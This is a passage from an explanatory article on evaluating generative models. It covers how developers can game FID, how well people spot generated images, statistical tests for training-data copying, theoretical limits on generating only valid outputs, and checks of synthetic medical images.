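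A developer could do the same to the date generator. Its Fréchet distance on month and day is 0.0015, all of it from the missing covariance of 0.36. Suppose the developer makes 1 January and 28 December each 0.12 percentage points more likely, and 28 January and 1 December each 0.12 points less likely. This raises the covariance to 0.36 and keeps every month and day number at its correct frequency, so the distance falls to 0. But impossible dates are as common as before, and the overlap with the real calendar falls from 97.7% to 97.5%.

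Yang and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Many changes to a generator can lower a score, and training favours those that lower it fastest, whether or not they fix the fault the score was meant to reveal. Even without using FID as a training loss, developers optimize for it, though less efficiently, when they pick the version or sampling settings with the best FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got their large improvements purely by selecting images. The more a developer has tried to improve FID, the weaker the evidence a good score provides.

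One reply is to train on several encoders and hold others out for evaluation. The next table gives the ratios for JiT-H, a larger generator, before and after Yang and colleagues trained it on three encoders. The trained version takes one step per image, down from 50.

| Encoder | Used in training | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | yes | 1.18 | 0.45 |
| MAE | yes | 5.65 | 0.43 |
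| SigLIP2 | yes | 11.91 | 1.68 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | no | 2.52 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | no | 4.28 | 2.10 |
| CLIP | no | 20.40 | 10.37 |

The average ratio fell by 86% for the three encoders used in training and by 51% for the three held back, so the improvement was real but smaller than the training encoders suggest. Averaged over the training encoders, the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. On CLIP features, however, their Fréchet distance is still about ten times that of real photographs, or roughly three times after taking the square root. Training the same generator on Inception alone improved its FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but worsened its FDr⁶ from 7.66 to 10.18.

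Gao and colleagues add an encoder that changes during training. In each round, the generator first reduces the distance, then the extra encoder adjusts to increase it, so a fault that it misses in one round may add to the distance in the next. The encoder could also increase the distance without revealing anything new, by multiplying all its features by a constant, so they rescale the features to keep the mean and covariance of the real images the same. For JiT-H, the average ratio on the three held-back encoders fell from 4.44 to 2.93.

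These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. A held-back encoder is a fair test only as long as nobody uses its score to choose between models, and the encoders in use may miss the same faults because all of them were trained on large collections of images. Yang and colleagues believe that some faults in generated images go undetected by every encoder they tried. Fréchet distances are also entering training in other ways. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a penalty to keep a generator's output close to the original while tuning it on a different reward.

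### How well people can spot generated photographs

In recent measurements, people's accuracy at spotting generated samples ranges from worse than guessing to about 85%. Some of this spread is due to better generators. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognise images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

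Older results may therefore overstate how well people can now spot generated images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. The generated pictures came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and similar models, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't tell the difference*. Roca and colleagues thought people would probably do worse with current models, as PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports.

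The choice of pictures matters as much as their age. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs. Their accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% on individual generated images and from 28% to 92% on individual photographs. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, more than 50,000 participants made nearly 750,000 judgements in this test, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such differences. An experimenter can therefore get a very high or very low average by selecting images. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão deliberately chose 120 difficult cases, and participants were right 54% of the time.

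The subject of the picture also affects how well people tell generated images from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants were right 69% of the time on everyday scenes and 60% on more sensitive ones. For generated images alone, the figures were 58% and 40%. Most participants in both groups said they would choose "AI-generated" when in doubt, but their low accuracy on generated images suggests that they often had no doubt. In another test of everyday scenes, *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, 161 participants mistook 37% of the generated images for human-made ones and 20% of the human-made images for generated ones.

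Two studies that tested faces generated with ChatGPT found very different detection rates, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how realistic a generator's images are. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of the generated faces and accepted 62% of the real ones as real, so they called generated faces real more often than photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large online experiment in which people judged one portrait at a time. They recognised 80% of the ChatGPT images, 89% of the images from Google's Imagen 3 and 86% of the real photographs. Many said they had looked for a painting-like appearance or odd textures. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and participants, and any of these could explain the gap.

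These results can't be compared directly with the FIDs of ImageNet generators, because most of the pictures came from commercial systems whose developers are not trying to reproduce ImageNet. They do show that people often fail to recognise generated images, but those images may still differ from real ones in ways that people miss. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), AI models that take images as input were better than young adults at spotting the generated portraits from that online experiment, although the models' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

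## Could a good score come from copying the training data?

A photograph copied from the training set would do well in all of these comparisons. People would judge it real, and any encoder would place it among the real images. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copycat" model that only outputs training images. Measured against the training set, its FID is 0 and its precision is 1, since each copy lies at the centre of a ball around a training image. Its recall is also 1 if it outputs every image once.

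Copying can produce a good score even when the reference set is held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a model that copied its training images had a better FID against the test images than the best models of the time, because training and test images come from the same distribution. But a small distance to a training image doesn't prove copying, since two independent photographs of a clear sky look alike. An evaluator therefore needs both the training and held-out images, to check whether generated samples lie closer to the training data than new real samples do.

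### A count of 1,000 samples

Suppose the training set and the held-out set are large and equal in size. For each of 1,000 generated samples, the evaluator checks which set contains the nearest real sample. If the generator has learned the distribution but not the particular training samples, the two sets are interchangeable, so the nearest sample is equally likely to come from either. The expected count for the training set is then 500, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. A count of 620 would be 7.6 standard deviations too high and would point to copying.

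If a share c of the output is copied and the rest splits evenly, the expected share nearer to the training set is c + (1 − c)/2. A count of 620 out of 1,000 fits c = 0.24, or 240 copies. It would also fit a generator that makes no exact copies but pulls many samples slightly towards training images, so someone has to look at the closest pairs to tell which happened. Rare copying is hard to detect this way. With n samples, copying raises the expected count by c√n standard deviations, so 1% copying would raise it by only 0.3 standard deviations with 1,000 samples, and by 2 with 40,000.

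The even split depends on several assumptions:

- Both sets are random draws from the same source. If the training scans came from one hospital and the held-out scans from another, the count would be too high without any copying.
- The sets are equal in size. With nine times as many training samples, the innocent count would be about 900.
- The sets share no near-duplicates. Otherwise a copied image may be just as close to its twin in the held-out set.
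- The generated samples are independent, and the real sets are large enough that neither happens to lie closer to the regions the generator favours.
- The distance is small between an image and an altered copy of it.

A generator of pure noise would pass, as it should, because it copies nothing.

### Comparing distances to the training set

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use the same three sets but measure how far each generated sample and each held-out sample is from its nearest training sample. They then pair every generated sample with every held-out sample and count the pairs in which the generated sample is farther. For example, let the training samples be 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Held-out samples at 0.4, 2.3 and 6.5 have distances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Generated samples at 0.1, 1.9 and 7.35 have distances of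 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35. The generated sample is farther in only one of the nine pairs, whereas a good generator would average 4.5.

For m generated and n held-out samples, the count U becomes a standard score:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A score well below 0 indicates copying, and one well above 0 indicates underfitting, meaning the generated samples are farther from the training data than new real samples are. With 1,000 generated and 1,000 new real samples, Z = −3.9 if the generated sample is farther from the training data in 45% of the pairs.

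A generator might copy in one region and produce distorted samples in another, and the two errors could cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, compute Z in each, and average the results to get a statistic called C_T. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) argues that the test is only guaranteed to work when copying happens across the whole distribution, because the clusters may not match the regions where a model copies. The paper gives an algorithm that will detect local copying given enough data.

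To check the test, Meehan and colleagues used a generator whose copying they could control. It picks a training point at random and adds Gaussian noise of width σ, so a tiny σ nearly reproduces the training set and a large one blurs it. The best width, somewhere in between, makes the held-out points most probable. On points arranged in two crescents, FID and the 2018 precision-recall curves barely changed from the best width down to near-exact copying. C_T was about 0 at the best width and dropped sharply at smaller widths. On handwritten digits, C_T was less exact and indicated slight copying at the best width.

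### Authenticity without a held-out set

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, judge each generated sample separately. They find the training sample nearest to it, then check whether any other training sample is closer to that training sample than the generated one is. If none is, they count the generated sample as unauthentic. The authenticity score is the share of generated samples that pass, so a low score is a sign of copying.

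They applied the authenticity test to a 2020 competition in which 16 entrants generated intensive-care records. The organisers had ranked the entries by how well predictive models worked after training on the generated data. The winner had added Gaussian noise to the real patients' records. Its precision and recall were competitive, but it was among the least authentic entries. This is a strong reason to test for copying, particularly when records are generated to protect patients.

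The score is harder to interpret on its own. In the example above, neighbouring training samples are 1 apart within each group and each of the three held-out samples is within 0.5 of a training sample, so the rule would classify all three as unauthentic, though none were copied. The same problem affects real photographs. In tests by Stein and colleagues on DINOv2 features, CIFAR-10's real test images had an authenticity of 72%, and all 13 generators scored higher. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 for a generator of COVID-19 patient data as meaning that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed. That interpretation holds only if new real records would score close to 1.

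### Feature likelihood

Jiralerspong and colleagues estimate a distribution from the generated samples and measure how probable the held-out data is under that distribution. Their method, first called the feature likelihood score and later the feature likelihood divergence (FLD), has four steps.

1. Encode the training, held-out and generated samples.
2. Centre a Gaussian on each generated sample.
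3. Choose the width of each Gaussian so that together they make the training samples as probable as possible.
4. Compute the probability density that the result gives to the held-out samples.

Copying lowers the density in step 4 because of how step 3 sets the widths. Suppose, with a single feature, that one generated sample is at 0 and a held-out sample is at 1. If the only training sample is 0.5 away from the generated one, the best width is 0.5 and the density at the held-out sample is 0.11. If it is 0.1 away, the width shrinks to 0.1 and the density falls below 10⁻²⁰. An exact copy would make the Gaussian a spike that gives no probability to anything else. (The full method gives every sample a small base likelihood when it fits the widths.)

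The FLD is −100/d times the logarithm of this density, minus a constant that puts a perfect generator at 0. Here d is the number of features, and a lower FLD is better. To check for copying, Jiralerspong and colleagues subtract the FLD on the held-out set from the FLD on the training set. A negative gap means the generated samples fit the training data better than the held-out data.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they altered a good generator's images and gradually replaced them with training images altered in the same way. The gap responded to the copies for every type of alteration. C_T failed to detect the copies under the largest alterations, and authenticity fell but never far enough to classify any set as copied. The FLD itself is less useful for detecting copying because it also rises with poor fidelity and low diversity, and it reacts more strongly to both than to copying unless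 every sample is a copy.

All six ImageNet generators tested had negative gaps, from −0.40 to −0.99. DiT-XL/2, which had the best FLD, had the most negative gap. It is unclear how much of this is due to copying. Fitting the widths to training images favours those images, so even a generator that doesn't copy may have a gap somewhat below 0.

### When lost variety looks like copying

In 2023, Stein and colleagues tested these measures on data with known faults. The real data were 1,000 training points and 1,000 held-out points from five Gaussian groups in two dimensions. They made sets of 1,000 "generated" points: new draws from the true distribution, copies of the training points, points only at the five group centres, and draws with too much spread.

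| Generated set | Authenticity | C_T | C_T with roles swapped | Feature-likelihood share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draws, no fault | 41% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Copies of training points | 0% | −25.3 | −16.7 | 90% |
| Group centres only | 20% | −16.1 | −0.9 | 60% |
| Spread 1.5 times too large | 47% | 7.2 | −0.6 | 59% |
| Spread 4.5 times too large | 77% | 18.4 | 1.4 | 55% |

The last column is the share of generated samples that fit the training set better than the held-out set, so a high value in that column signals copying. All four measures detect the copies. But C_T is also strongly negative for the group centres, which contain no copies, because a point in the middle of a group is closer to many training points than a typical held-out point is. Authenticity is lower for a perfect generator than for one with far too much spread, so a developer could raise it by making the samples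 worse.

The same confusion occurred with real generators. When Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images that the CIFAR-10 models had never seen, C_T and authenticity barely changed, so these scores reflected something other than copying. On ImageNet, DiT-XL/2 had a C_T of 34 with its normal setting and −43 with strong guidance, which makes the pictures more alike, even though the trained network was the same. A direct search found no conclusive pixel-level copies from any model on ImageNet.

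Swapping the roles of the training and generated sets largely fixes C_T in the two-dimensional test. The swapped version compares the distances of training and held-out samples from the generated set, so it treats the two real sets alike, as the count of 1,000 does. But on CIFAR-10 models, it still didn't correlate well with the number of copies Stein and colleagues found by direct search.

They recommend that search. For each generated image, it divides the pixel distance to the nearest training image by that training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A low ratio marks a likely copy. The division matters because plain images are close to many others. Someone has to tune the threshold and the number of neighbours by hand for each collection, then look at the matches, so they advise against using the method to rank models.

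### Three scores for radiology images

*M3-Score* (2026) reports copying separately from fidelity and diversity. Its memorisation rate is the share of generated images that are closer to some real image than a typical real image is to its nearest real neighbour. It measures fidelity with a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and diversity with the coverage metric of Naeem and colleagues. Each score uses features from a different depth of RadioDINO, an encoder trained on radiology images.

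The main test used brain scans and a diffusion model trained on 38,781 slices from 1,251 patients. The reference set was 500 slices from different patients. The model's squared MMD was 0.073, its coverage 0.38 and its memorisation rate 0.010. When the researchers replaced part of its output with near-copies of real slices, the memorisation rate closely followed the share of copies:

| Share of near-copies | Memorisation rate | Squared MMD | Coverage |
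|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.308 | 0.035 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.506 | 0.017 | 0.98 |

Copying improved both of the other scores, so anyone who saw only those would have preferred the copying model.

Reporting a separate memorisation rate is better than reporting a single number, but it doesn't solve the problem found in 2023. Real slices from 500 other patients had a memorisation rate of 0.478, about as expected, because the threshold is the median distance between real neighbours. A set in which half the images are near-copies has almost the same rate, 0.506. The diffusion model's rate may therefore be low mainly because its images don't closely resemble real ones, and a better model would have a higher rate without copying anything.

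Another problem is that the reference set holds only 1.3% of the slices the model was trained on, and the 500 slices from other patients were training data too. A model that reproduced exactly those 500 slices would get the same scores as they do, with a squared MMD of 0, coverage of 0.97 and a memorisation rate of 0.478. These scores would not show that it had copied them. Finding such copies would require searching the full training set and comparing the result with patients whose scans the model never saw.

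### When diffusion models start to copy

A diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly would copy its training data. The model learns to predict a clean image from a noisy one, x. On a finite training set, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level. For example, if the training set is the numbers 0 and 1, and x is 0.6, the best prediction is 0.52 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1 it is 1.00, because nearly all the weight is on the closer number. As the noise goes to zero, the nearest training image takes all the weight, so a network that made the best prediction at every step would always end on a training image.

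Diffusion models can produce new images because real networks fall short of this optimum and smooth over the gaps between training images. Larger networks and smaller training sets should therefore lead to more copying. Duplicates should also increase copying, since an image that appears ten times gets ten times the weight.

The evidence from Stein and colleagues mostly fits. They searched for copies among 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators. On CIFAR-10, which has many duplicates, most generators produced exact copies, and the more complex models tended to copy more. Jiralerspong and colleagues noticed that a car that appears several times in the training set was copied especially often. Stein and colleagues found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet or on the face and bedroom datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images closely reproduced the content of a training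 image without matching its pixels, and some of those looked no more like that training image than its own neighbours did.

These searches date from 2023 and did not look for images assembled from parts of several training pictures. They also compared different models and collections, so they don't isolate the effect of network size or training-set size.

Even a perfect test for copying would show only that a sample is new, not that it is valid. If the training set contains each of the 365 dates of a non-leap year once, every valid date the generator prints is a copy. The only new dates it can print are 29 February, which that year does not have, and the six dates that no year has, such as 30 February.

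## Can real samples alone show that a generated instance is valid?

A generated date that is missing from the training data may be a mistake, like 30 February, or a real day that nobody has recorded yet. Scores that compare generated samples with real ones measure only closeness, which doesn't determine whether an instance is valid.

Suppose a clinic opens on 1 January of a non-leap year. By the end of June its register holds a birth on every date so far, and someone fits a generator to it. With month and day as coordinates, four generated dates lie at these distances from the nearest date in the register:

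| Generated date | Distance | Close to the register? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | yes | yes |
| 30 February | 1 | yes | no |
| 31 November | 5.1 | no | no |
| 25 December | 6 | no | yes |

Distance gives the right result for 14 March, which is valid, and 31 November, which is not. But 30 February gets a good score, and precision with k = 3 counts it as real, even though the date doesn't exist. 25 December is valid but gets the worst score of the four. This matters most to people who use a generator to discover things, such as new molecules, because they want valid instances that differ from the known ones, and a distance metric gives those worse scores.

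The penalty is fair if the question is whether the generator matches the register, but no improvement to the metric would make it a test of validity. The validity of 29 February depends on the target domain, while a score calculated only from the register and the generated dates is the same for every domain, so it must be wrong about 29 February in at least one. An evaluator also needs a validity check or an assumption about the rules.

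### Validity as a set

Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Let X be everything a generator could output, V the valid part of X, and p the real distribution, which they assume never produces anything invalid. A developer chooses a model q from a family Q of candidates. The model's validity is q(V), the probability that a sample from it is valid. A loss measures its coverage:

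Loss(p, q) = the average of L(qₓ) over real items x drawn from p

Here qₓ is the probability the model gives to x, and L is a function that falls as qₓ rises and never exceeds M. In the simplest case, L is 1 if the model cannot produce x and 0 if it can, so the loss is the share of real data that the model cannot produce.

The developer has real samples, all of them valid, and an "invalidity oracle", a yes-or-no validity check that works on any item. The goal is a model that has a loss at most ε₁ above that of the best fully valid model in the set Q and generates invalid items with probability at most ε₂.

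For the date generator, X is the 372 pairs of month and day, V is the 365 real dates, and Q is the set of generators that draw month and day independently. The generator fitted earlier has a loss of 0 in the simplest sense because it can produce every real date, but it can also produce the seven impossible ones. A generator in Q is fully valid only if every month it uses has every day it uses. The best such generator uses all twelve months and days 1 to 28, which gives 336 dates and a loss of 29/365, or 7.9%, so no generator in Q is both valid and complete.

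Ordinary fitting selects the generator that produces impossible dates. It penalizes a model heavily for giving a real date no probability, but only slightly for putting 1.24% of its probability on impossible dates. Hanneke and colleagues call the cause "model error", meaning that the real distribution is not in the family the developer is fitting. More real dates would not help, since the generator already has every frequency exactly right.

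### A needle in a haystack

A learner is "proper" if it has to return a member of the model family Q. Hanneke and colleagues give a small example of how this requirement can greatly increase the number of validity checks needed. Suppose every real sample is the number 0. For each number i from 1 to a million, Q has one model that outputs 0 half the time and i the other half. Only 0 and one secret number are valid. The real samples contain no information about the secret number, so a proper learner has to check candidates one at a time, which takes about 500,000 checks on average.

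The paper also proves that the same thing can happen with a more natural family of models. Each item has d yes-or-no features, and each model sets some features to "no" and chooses the others at random. Every real item has exactly one "yes". An item with fewer than d/6 yeses is always valid, and one with more is valid only if all its yeses fall within a secret set of d/3 features. The best valid model randomises exactly the secret features. These can't be identified from real items, or by checking items with fewer than d/6 yeses, which are always valid, or more than d/3, which are always invalid. Each remaining check can rule out at most one candidate for the secret set, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. With 4,320 features, the proof uses about 485 million candidates. A proper learner, which must choose a model from this family, therefore needs exponentially many checks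 to come close to the best coverage while keeping less than a quarter of its output invalid, however many real samples it has.

The example with the secret number has an easy solution if the learner may leave the family, which is to output 0 every time. This is always valid and has the best possible loss (though it also copies the training data). Hanneke and colleagues show that leaving the family always makes a reasonable number of checks sufficient. Their algorithm works like this:

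1. Start an empty list of invalid items.
2. Choose the model in Q that best fits the real samples among those that cannot produce anything on the list.
3. Generate a batch from it and check every sample. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise add the invalid ones to the list and go back to step 2.
4. If this has not succeeded after R rounds, pick one of the R models at random and filter its output. Release an item only if some later model could also have produced it, and otherwise release an item already known to be valid.

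The filter in step 4 keeps out most invalid items because later models avoid everything on the list. An invalid item gets through only if it was not in the chosen model's batch, and the batches are large enough to make such items rare. The filter also reduces coverage only slightly. For any real item, only one of the R models is the last that can produce it, so choosing a model at random loses the item with probability at most 1/R.

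The number of checks grows in proportion to (1/ε₁²) × (1/ε₂) × log |Q|, where ε₁ is the permitted loss of coverage, ε₂ is the permitted share of invalid output, and |Q| is the number of models in the family. Halving ε₂ doubles the number of checks, and halving ε₁ quadruples it.

The dates example, with the simplest loss, shows how the algorithm works. Suppose the first batch contains 31 April. The next model must exclude either April, which has 30 real dates, or the 31st, which has seven, so it excludes the 31st. If 30 February appears next, the model excludes the 30th, and after 29 February it excludes the 29th. The remaining 336 dates are all valid, and the algorithm stops.

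This result is only as good as the best valid model in the family, which misses 29 real dates. A developer who checked every draw and discarded the impossible dates could still generate all 365 real ones, though the 31sts would appear too rarely. The algorithm also assumes that a model can rule an item out completely. Language models commonly give every string some nonzero probability, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, so a developer would have to settle for a model that almost never produces a ruled-out item, and the proof does not cover that case.

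### How many samples to check

The date generator has a 29% chance of producing 100 dates with no impossible ones. In general, if a share ε of the output is invalid, n independent samples are all valid with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the output is invalid, an evaluator needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 samples with no failures.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Checks needed, all passed |
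|---|---|
| less than 5% invalid | 59 |
| less than 1% invalid | 299 |
| less than 0.1% invalid | 2,995 |
| less than 0.01% invalid | 29,956 |

If no failures are allowed, the number of samples needed is about 3 divided by the permitted share of invalid output. The date generator, with 1.24% invalid output, would pass the test with 299 samples only 2.4% of the time. But a generator with only 0.2% invalid output would still have a 45% chance of producing at least one invalid sample and failing. An evaluator who wants to allow one failure needs 473 samples to support the same claim, and has to decide this before seeing the results.

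Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. If a developer tries 20 versions that each produce 1% invalid output, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 299 checks. Experts may also miss invalid samples. If an expert overlooks half of them, 299 clean checks support an upper limit of 2% invalid output, rather than 1%.

The generator's own probabilities are a poor guide to validity, since it produces 30 February more often than 31 January. Even a very low failure rate describes only the output as a whole, so anyone who needs to know whether a particular instance is valid has to check that instance.

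### When real samples are enough

A good reply is that nobody checks the dates produced by a program that has the calendar built in. Similarly, if the developer has the right family of models, a model that fits the real data well might also generate only valid instances.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, prove that real samples alone are enough to keep invalid outputs rare when the real distribution is one of the candidate models and the developer picks the candidate that makes the real samples most probable. Suppose a candidate puts 1% of its probability on invalid items, leaving 99% for valid ones. Divide the probability it gives to n real samples by the probability the real distribution gives them. Averaged over possible sets of real samples, this ratio is at most 0.99ⁿ. With 299 samples that is just under 0.05, so the candidate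 has less than a 5% chance of fitting them as well as the real distribution does. With a million such candidates, 1,673 samples are enough to keep the chance that any of them does so below 5%.

In this setting, 299 real samples can replace 299 checks. But the condition is hard to meet. The date generator fails it, and no amount of real data removes its impossible dates. With a large neural network, a developer can hope that the model family contains something very close to the real distribution, but real samples cannot show that it contains the distribution exactly. The proof also assumes that the developer finds the best-fitting model, which training does not guarantee.

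Built-in rules can also guarantee validity without checks, but they can reduce coverage. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which every opening brace needs a closing one. A simple model that chooses each character based on the previous n cannot keep track of arbitrarily long formulas. It can still guarantee matched braces by always closing a brace within n characters and never putting one pair inside another, but this excludes valid formulas with nested braces. Rules also guarantee only the properties they cover. A calendar program that never prints 30 February might still print 14 March as the birthday of someone born in October.

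Often the developer knows what kind of rule applies but not its details. For example, we might know that each month's valid days run from the 1st to some last day, but not what the last days are. In learning theory, the flexibility of such a class of rules is measured by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the rules can sort into valid and invalid in every possible way. Here it is 12, because the rules can accept or reject one date in each month independently, but not two dates in the same month. For instance, no rule in the class rejects 15 April and accepts 30 April.

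Rittler and Chaudhuri show that a developer can then fit a model, check some of its output, find a rule in the class that agrees with the results, and discard whatever that rule rejects. If reasonably good models are not almost entirely invalid, this takes roughly the VC dimension divided by ε₂ checks, regardless of ε₁. Someone who could choose which dates to check would need even fewer. Given a register of every date in a non-leap year, five checks determine the whole calendar: 29 February and the 31st of April, June, September and November.

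For this class of rules, real dates alone can be enough to avoid accepting any impossible date. We can do this by accepting only dates allowed by every rule that fits the register, which here means accepting dates in each month up to the latest day recorded for that month. However, if the register covers only a non-leap year, this method rejects 29 February, even if the target domain is the dates of any year.

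The cautious strategy fails for other simple rules. Suppose each item has two numerical features, a straight line separates valid items from invalid ones, and the real samples all lie on a circle. For any new point on the circle, a line can cut off that point and leave every real sample on the valid side. The strategy must therefore reject every new point on the circle, no matter how many samples it has. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, recount the general condition, known since the late 1980s. The cautious strategy works when the class still has a finite VC dimension after adding every rule formed by applying several of its rules together. They also prove that straight-line rules become learnable if the learner can check the validity of items it chooses. Some classes remain unlearnable even then. For example, if there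 are infinitely many possible items and the rule may allow either all of them or all but one, no fixed number of checks is guaranteed to find the exception.

Knowing how often valid items should appear also helps, because an item's absence is then evidence that it is invalid. If 30 February were valid and all dates were equally common, there would be only a 0.03% chance of it missing from 3,000 birth dates. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies this setting, in which real samples are spread evenly over a valid set. If the set comes from a class with a limited VC dimension, real samples alone are enough to learn a generator that is close to correct, although the computation may take exponentially long.

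They also show that this obstacle can be unavoidable, assuming that a certain kind of secure digital signature exists. Anyone can check a signature, but a program that learned to produce new valid ones from examples would be forging them. It is also a strong assumption that all valid instances are equally common. In a register covering many years, about one birth in 1,461 falls on 29 February, so a random sample of 3,000 births would miss that date 13% of the time. Anyone making that assumption would then wrongly conclude that the date does not exist.

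### Validity against breadth

Never accepting an impossible date meant also rejecting 29 February, which is a valid one. Theorists of language generation have studied how large this kind of loss has to be. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary chooses a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates known to both sides. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not revealed, and it never learns whether its output was valid.

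They prove that, for any list of candidate sets, some generator eventually stops making mistakes. But it may do so by producing only a narrow range of valid instances. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and, for each possible floor, the set of whole numbers from that floor upwards. The adversary has so far revealed the numbers from −5 to 40. A generator that continues with 41, 42 and so on will always produce valid numbers, but never a new negative one. A generator that tries −6 may be wrong, and no finite set of examples can prove that there is no floor.

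*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that the conflict is general. For most lists of candidate languages, a generator that works token by token, as language models do, cannot end up producing all of the language and nothing else. If it also receives examples marked as invalid, it can do so for every list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the whole-number example, the generator could work as if there were no floor until it received a number marked invalid.

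Producing part of the language is much easier. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) ranks the strings and measures the share that a generator eventually produces. It presents a generator that always covers at least a fixed positive share while making only finitely many mistakes. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised that share to one half. No generator can guarantee more in general, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them. If the generator could produce nine strings for every one revealed, the limit would be nine tenths.

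A generator that covers half of a language overall can still neglect an entire topic. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) measures coverage within every sufficiently large region instead. For some lists of candidate languages, any generator that eventually becomes valid can be forced to leave regions of any size almost empty. When strings have two or more coordinates, the generator that does best for one possible language may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which to favour.

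These games allow unlimited time and assume the worst about the order of the examples, so they do not predict how often a particular model will fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a bound on the error rate itself. They use a language model as a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

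error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 25% of the statements, at least 49.7% of the birthdays it generates are wrong, even if its training data contained no errors. These wrong birthdays are mostly dates that exist, so a calendar would not catch them. A model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", which again gives up breadth to gain validity.

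*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of invalid output arbitrarily small. This counters the idea that hallucination is unavoidable, but it establishes only that suitable data exist, not that anyone can collect them. A user would still need a way to tell whether a given model's probability of invalid output was that low.

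Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider that user's position in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector sees valid examples one after another, can ask whether the generator is able to produce any given item, and must eventually settle on whether all of the generator's output is valid. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying which language on a list of candidates the examples come from, which is impossible for most lists. In the whole-number example, a detector facing a generator of all whole numbers would have to decide whether the valid numbers have a floor. If the detector also sees invalid examples labelled as invalid, it can always succeed eventually.

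## What happens when generated instances are checked in their own domain?

Anyone can check the date generator's output against a calendar. No comparable reference exists for mammograms or patient records, so medical researchers use partial substitutes. They simulate images with known properties, take the measurements that radiologists take, ask specialists to judge the samples, or test whether a program learns anything useful from the generated data. Several studies have applied one of these checks and a distributional score to the same samples, and the two often disagree.

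### Simulated images with known statistics

Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, took their training images from simulators, so they knew what a correct image should contain. They trained the generator StyleGAN2 separately on several collections of at least 100,000 images, including textures like those in mammograms, ultrasound speckle, and slices through a virtual breast. The 10,000 images they generated for each test looked realistic, with the right overall mix of grey levels and the right relationship between brightness at different points.

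The errors appeared in quantities measured on each image separately. In the virtual breast, the distribution of the ratio of fat to glandular tissue has four peaks, one for each breast type that radiologists distinguish. This ratio affects both the risk of cancer and how well a mammogram can detect it. The generator left out or distorted many of the peaks. During training, FID settled steadily while the mismatch in the ratio fluctuated, so a developer who used FID to decide when to stop could unknowingly have stopped when the mismatch was large.

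In another test, half the training images were sharp textures and half were blurred versions, to imitate two scanners of different quality. FID was about as good as it was for collections with a single type of image, but the generator failed to reproduce the coarseness and complexity of the blurred half.

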